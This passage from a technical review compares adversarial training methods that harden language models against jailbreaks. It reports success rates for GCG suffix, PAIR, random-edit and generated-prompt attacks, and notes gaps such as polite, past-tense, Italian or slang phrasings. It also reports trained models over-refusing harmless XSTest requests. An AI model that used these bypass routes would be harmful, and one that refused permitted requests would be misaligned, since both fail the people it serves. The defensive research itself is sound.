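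*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical reason. Fu and Wang study a linear transformer, a much simplified language model, that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. An attacker may alter the last few examples, much as a suffix alters the end of a request. They prove an upper limit on the model's error under this attack, and the limit falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. Chat models are not linear, so the proof makes the experimental results more plausible but does not fully explain them.

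### Perturbed activations and paraphrased requests

The search can also work on activations deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the embeddings and the activations at four layers. After this training, GCG succeeded against Llama 3 8B 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.9% after refusal training alone. The success rate of the rewording attack PAIR fell from 14.3% to 3.3%.

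Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, do not search for attacks. While the model trains on harmful requests, they erase the refusal direction from some of its activations, so it has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. They recompute the direction every four training steps because it shifts as the weights change. One of the models they compare against was trained on the same requests and refusals with nothing erased.

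| Model | Training | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 27.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals only | 28.3 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal direction erased | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusals only | 57.5 | 43.4 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal direction erased | 16.6 | 21.8 |

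Training Llama 3 on five thousand more harmful requests paired with refusals did not lower the success rate of suffix attacks, but training on the same requests with the direction erased halved it. Mistral answered 41% of harmful requests even without an attack, so it had more to gain from training on plain refusals. This training helped Mistral considerably against rewording but only slightly against suffixes.

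*MixAT* (2025) combines perturbations with changes in wording. In half of the training batches, it replaces each harmful request with a paraphrase based on one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches the embeddings around the paraphrase. The allowed inputs for a request x are therefore

{ x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The evaluation used 40 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any of the attacks worked on it. For Llama 3 8B, attackers broke 82.5% of requests after CAT and 70.0% after training on paraphrases alone. Alternating between paraphrases and perturbations reduced the share to 37.5%, and perturbing the paraphrases themselves reduced it to 25.0%. But the model then answered only 40.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 98.0% before training and 84.4% after training on paraphrases alone.

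Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same models. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr 7B trained with CAT and 40% against Zephyr 7B trained with R2D2. *MixAT* tested the released versions of both models and found 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. It also found that the R2D2 model answered only 30% of simple harmless questions, so some of its resistance probably came from a general tendency to refuse.

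### Coverage error and search error

Hu and colleagues describe the aim of adversarial training as a low average loss over all the requests people might make, each with its worst perturbation. Training can fall short of this aim because the inner search misses the worst perturbation (search error) or because the data set doesn't represent the full range of requests (coverage error). They say covering this range is especially hard because robust learning needs so many examples, as Schmidt and colleagues showed for images.

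A better search does not reduce coverage error. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this when they chatted with their own models and with R2D2. The training requests were mostly commands such as "Tell me", and the models refused requests phrased that way, even a request for a story, but answered harmful requests that began with "Could you please". The perturbations used in training evidently did not cover the change from a command to a polite question.

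Giving more weight to difficult examples does not reduce coverage error either. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, weight each training example by

exp( loss / τ )

where a smaller τ concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss. With τ = 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1. For Mistral 7B, this cut the average attack success rate of one continuous method from 44.1% to 20.6%. A past-tense request that is not in the data still has a weight of zero, whatever its loss would have been.

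The two errors correspond roughly to data-specific and model-specific weaknesses, which Hu and colleagues define using two probabilities. The first, q(x), is the probability of a prompt x among natural exchanges that contain a harmful answer. The second, p(x), is the same probability according to one particular model. A prompt is data-specific if q(x) is high and model-specific if p(x) is well above q(x).

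### Prompts generated from harmful answers

To find data-specific prompts, they start from the answer and work backwards. An ordinary chat model predicts an answer from a prompt, but the diffusion model LLaDA can also fill in a missing prompt. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), works as follows:

1. Take the opening of a harmful answer from HarmBench's training data and have LLaDA fill in 1,000 prompts that could have come before it.
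2. Give each prompt to the model that is to be trained, and have a judge model score how harmful its reply is.
3. Keep the 16 highest-scoring prompts for each kind of harmful request, or 1,600 in total.
4. Train on these prompts with the embedding search of CAT, along with ordinary conversations on which the model should stay close to its original predictions.

Because of step 2, the data consists of generated prompts on which this particular model fails, rather than simply a wider sample of natural language.

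The paper also gives a bound on how far training on generated prompts can mislead a developer. Let R_true be the average loss over natural prompts that lead to harmful answers, and R_gen the average over generated ones. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

|R_true − R_gen| ≤ 2Mε

Here ε is the average total variation distance between the distributions of natural and generated prompts for the same answer, and no longer the size of a perturbation. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. The proof starts with a single answer, for which the average of a quantity between −M and M can differ between the two distributions by at most 2M times their distance. Averaged over all answers, the difference is therefore at most 2Mε.

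With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 0.2. Suppose 10% of natural prompts are in the past tense and the generator never writes any. If the trained model has a loss of 1 on past-tense prompts and −1 on all others, R_gen is −1 and R_true is −0.8, so the gap reaches the 0.2 limit. An attacker who uses the past tense succeeds as often as before, even though the average loss is low.

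The bound has little bearing on the experiments. Hu and colleagues do not measure ε. They note that developers can limit the loss by clipping it, but their own training removed the soft cut-offs that CAT had used. The theorem also covers everything the generator writes, whereas training used only the top 16 prompts in 1,000. Keeping only the top 1.6% of a distribution moves it a distance of 0.984 from the original. Even if the generator were within 0.1 of natural language, the selected prompts would be at least 0.884 away. With M = 1, the bound would then be at least about 1.77, while the largest possible difference is 2.

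### Results on two models

The tests used 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. For the random edits, the attacker tried 1,000 copies of each request with scrambled words, odd capitals and changed characters. For repeated sampling, the attacker sent each request unchanged 1,000 times. For the generated prompts, the attacker made 1,024 attempts using the same diffusion method that produced the training data. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

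| Model | Training | GCG suffix (%) | PAIR (%) | Random edits (%) | Repeated sampling (%) | Generated prompts (%) | Any attack (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT with suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
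| Llama 3 8B | Generated prompts, no search | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT with suffixes | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

CAT cut the success rate of suffixes on Llama 3 from 39% to 4%, but generated prompts still worked on 88% of requests. After training on generated prompts without the search, generated prompts worked on only 23% of requests, but random edits still worked on 88%. DAT was the only method that defended reasonably well against both kinds of attack.

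CAT can fail on 88% of requests even if it stops most natural prompts, because each request gets 1,024 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 0.2% chance would be enough to break 88% of requests, and DAT's 32% would correspond to a chance of about 0.04%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation gives a sense of how rare the remaining failures may be.

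Both trained models also answered far fewer of XSTest's harmless requests. After DAT, Llama 3 answered 116 of the 250, down from 165, and Qwen2.5 answered 116, down from 187. CAT caused the same drop for Llama 3 and a smaller one for Qwen2.5. Hu and colleagues could keep more of the model's compliance by adjusting the training. When compliance stayed close to its original level, however, DAT made the model only about as robust to generated prompts as the earlier methods did.

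### How many prompts, and which ones

Increasing the number of generated training prompts for each kind of harmful request from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of generated prompts on Llama 3 from 54% to 22%. Compliance with harmless requests stayed at around 40%. The 22% is lower than the 32% in the table, perhaps because these runs used settings that made the model refuse more.

The choice of prompts mattered more than the number. Hu and colleagues also trained a model on the 16 least effective of each 1,000 prompts. At equal compliance, 61% of requests remained vulnerable to generated prompts, compared with 22% for a model trained on the 16 most effective. Training on one highly effective prompt per request worked better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

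They conclude that training data has to come from natural, high-likelihood attacks. The comparison supports a narrower claim, because they ranked prompts by whether they drew a harmful answer from a model, not by how natural they were. The bottom 16 may have included garbled text, or harmless prompts that had lost the original request. DataRx and self-mined hardness, which choose existing prompts by a model's own failures, also beat random selection, and choosing prompts by model failures could explain most of this result too.

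### Attacks that neither method trained on

DAT's largest advantage is against the attack that generates prompts the same way DAT does. The test used new harmful requests but a kind of attack already used in training, so this is the easiest of the four levels of generalisation. R2D2 had a similar advantage against GCG.

The any-attack score depends heavily on this one test. Without generated prompts, the score must lie between that of the strongest remaining attack and the sum of the remaining attacks' scores. For Llama 3, that range is 13% to 17% after CAT, 4% to 10% after MixAT and 8% to 18% after DAT. The lead of 36% over 77% disappears, and MixAT may well come out ahead, although it had trained on suffixes.

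Neither CAT nor DAT trained on the other four attacks, so their scores on these can be compared directly. For Llama 3, the average score is 4.25% after CAT and 4.5% after DAT, with the same compliance on harmless requests. DAT did better against PAIR (8% compared with 13%) and worse against suffixes (8% compared with 4%), but each of these two differences is only four or five requests out of 100.

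DAT's advantage over CAT is clearer on Qwen2.5, where attacks succeeded 2% of the time on average against the DAT model and 8.5% against the CAT model. For PAIR, the attack most like an ordinary rewording, the success rate was 14% against CAT and zero against DAT. But the DAT model refused more harmless requests, and its inner search used 40 steps in training, twice as many as CAT's. MixAT scored about the same as DAT on PAIR, random edits and repeated sampling, but its model refused even more harmless requests.

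The paper's first examples of coverage error are past-tense and translated requests, but none of its attacks uses either, so it is unclear whether DAT closes those gaps.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for training on a wider range of attacks in *CHASE*. They trained an attacker model to reword harmful requests without showing it any known jailbreaks, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the rewordings that had worked. Across five other kinds of attack, the average harmfulness score fell by 43.2%. They report that an otherwise identical model trained on a single fixed family of attacks did not generalise to these five. The protection was weaker against PAIR, where the score fell by only 20% to 28% compared with the original model. The retrained Llama model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its score on a conversation test fell from 7.42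 to 5.50 out of 10, and it refused harmless requests involving fiction or role-play more often.

### Implications for data from gradient attacks

Gradients were useful in all these studies as part of the training procedure. The embedding search protected models against suffixes and random edits, and nobody had to read a perturbation or write an example based on it. DAT's new prompts came from a generator and a judge, and selecting them required no gradients from the model being trained.

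Adding suffixes to the training data mostly protected against suffixes. When *MixAT* made them 10% of the training mix, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 22.5% to 2.5%. In Hu and colleagues' tests, generated prompts still succeeded on 77% of requests to that version of the model. However, MixAT had also trained on persuasive paraphrases, which are natural language, so training on suffixes does not fully explain the failure. The paraphrases may have covered a different part of the range of prompts than the generated prompts did.

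A fixed collection of attacks also becomes less useful as the model changes. In MixAT, generating all the attacks on the original Llama 3 instead of updating them during training raised the share of requests that attackers could break from 25% to 52.5%. Examples that people write after studying one round of attacks would also stay the same as the model changes, although a natural prompt that exposes a shared weakness might remain useful for longer than a suffix.

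Successful suffixes may be easier to interpret after adversarial training. Among the GCG attacks that still worked on Yu and colleagues' retrained Llama 3, one contained words that led the model to answer in Italian, and another led it to answer in slang. The researchers suggest that the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction were too narrow in language and style, and that more varied ones would help. These are only a few selected examples, but a developer can use them to decide what prompts to write, which was rarely true of the suffixes in earlier sections. A developer can also easily check the suggestion without a suffix, by sending the model plain harmful requests in Italian or slang and counting how many it answers.
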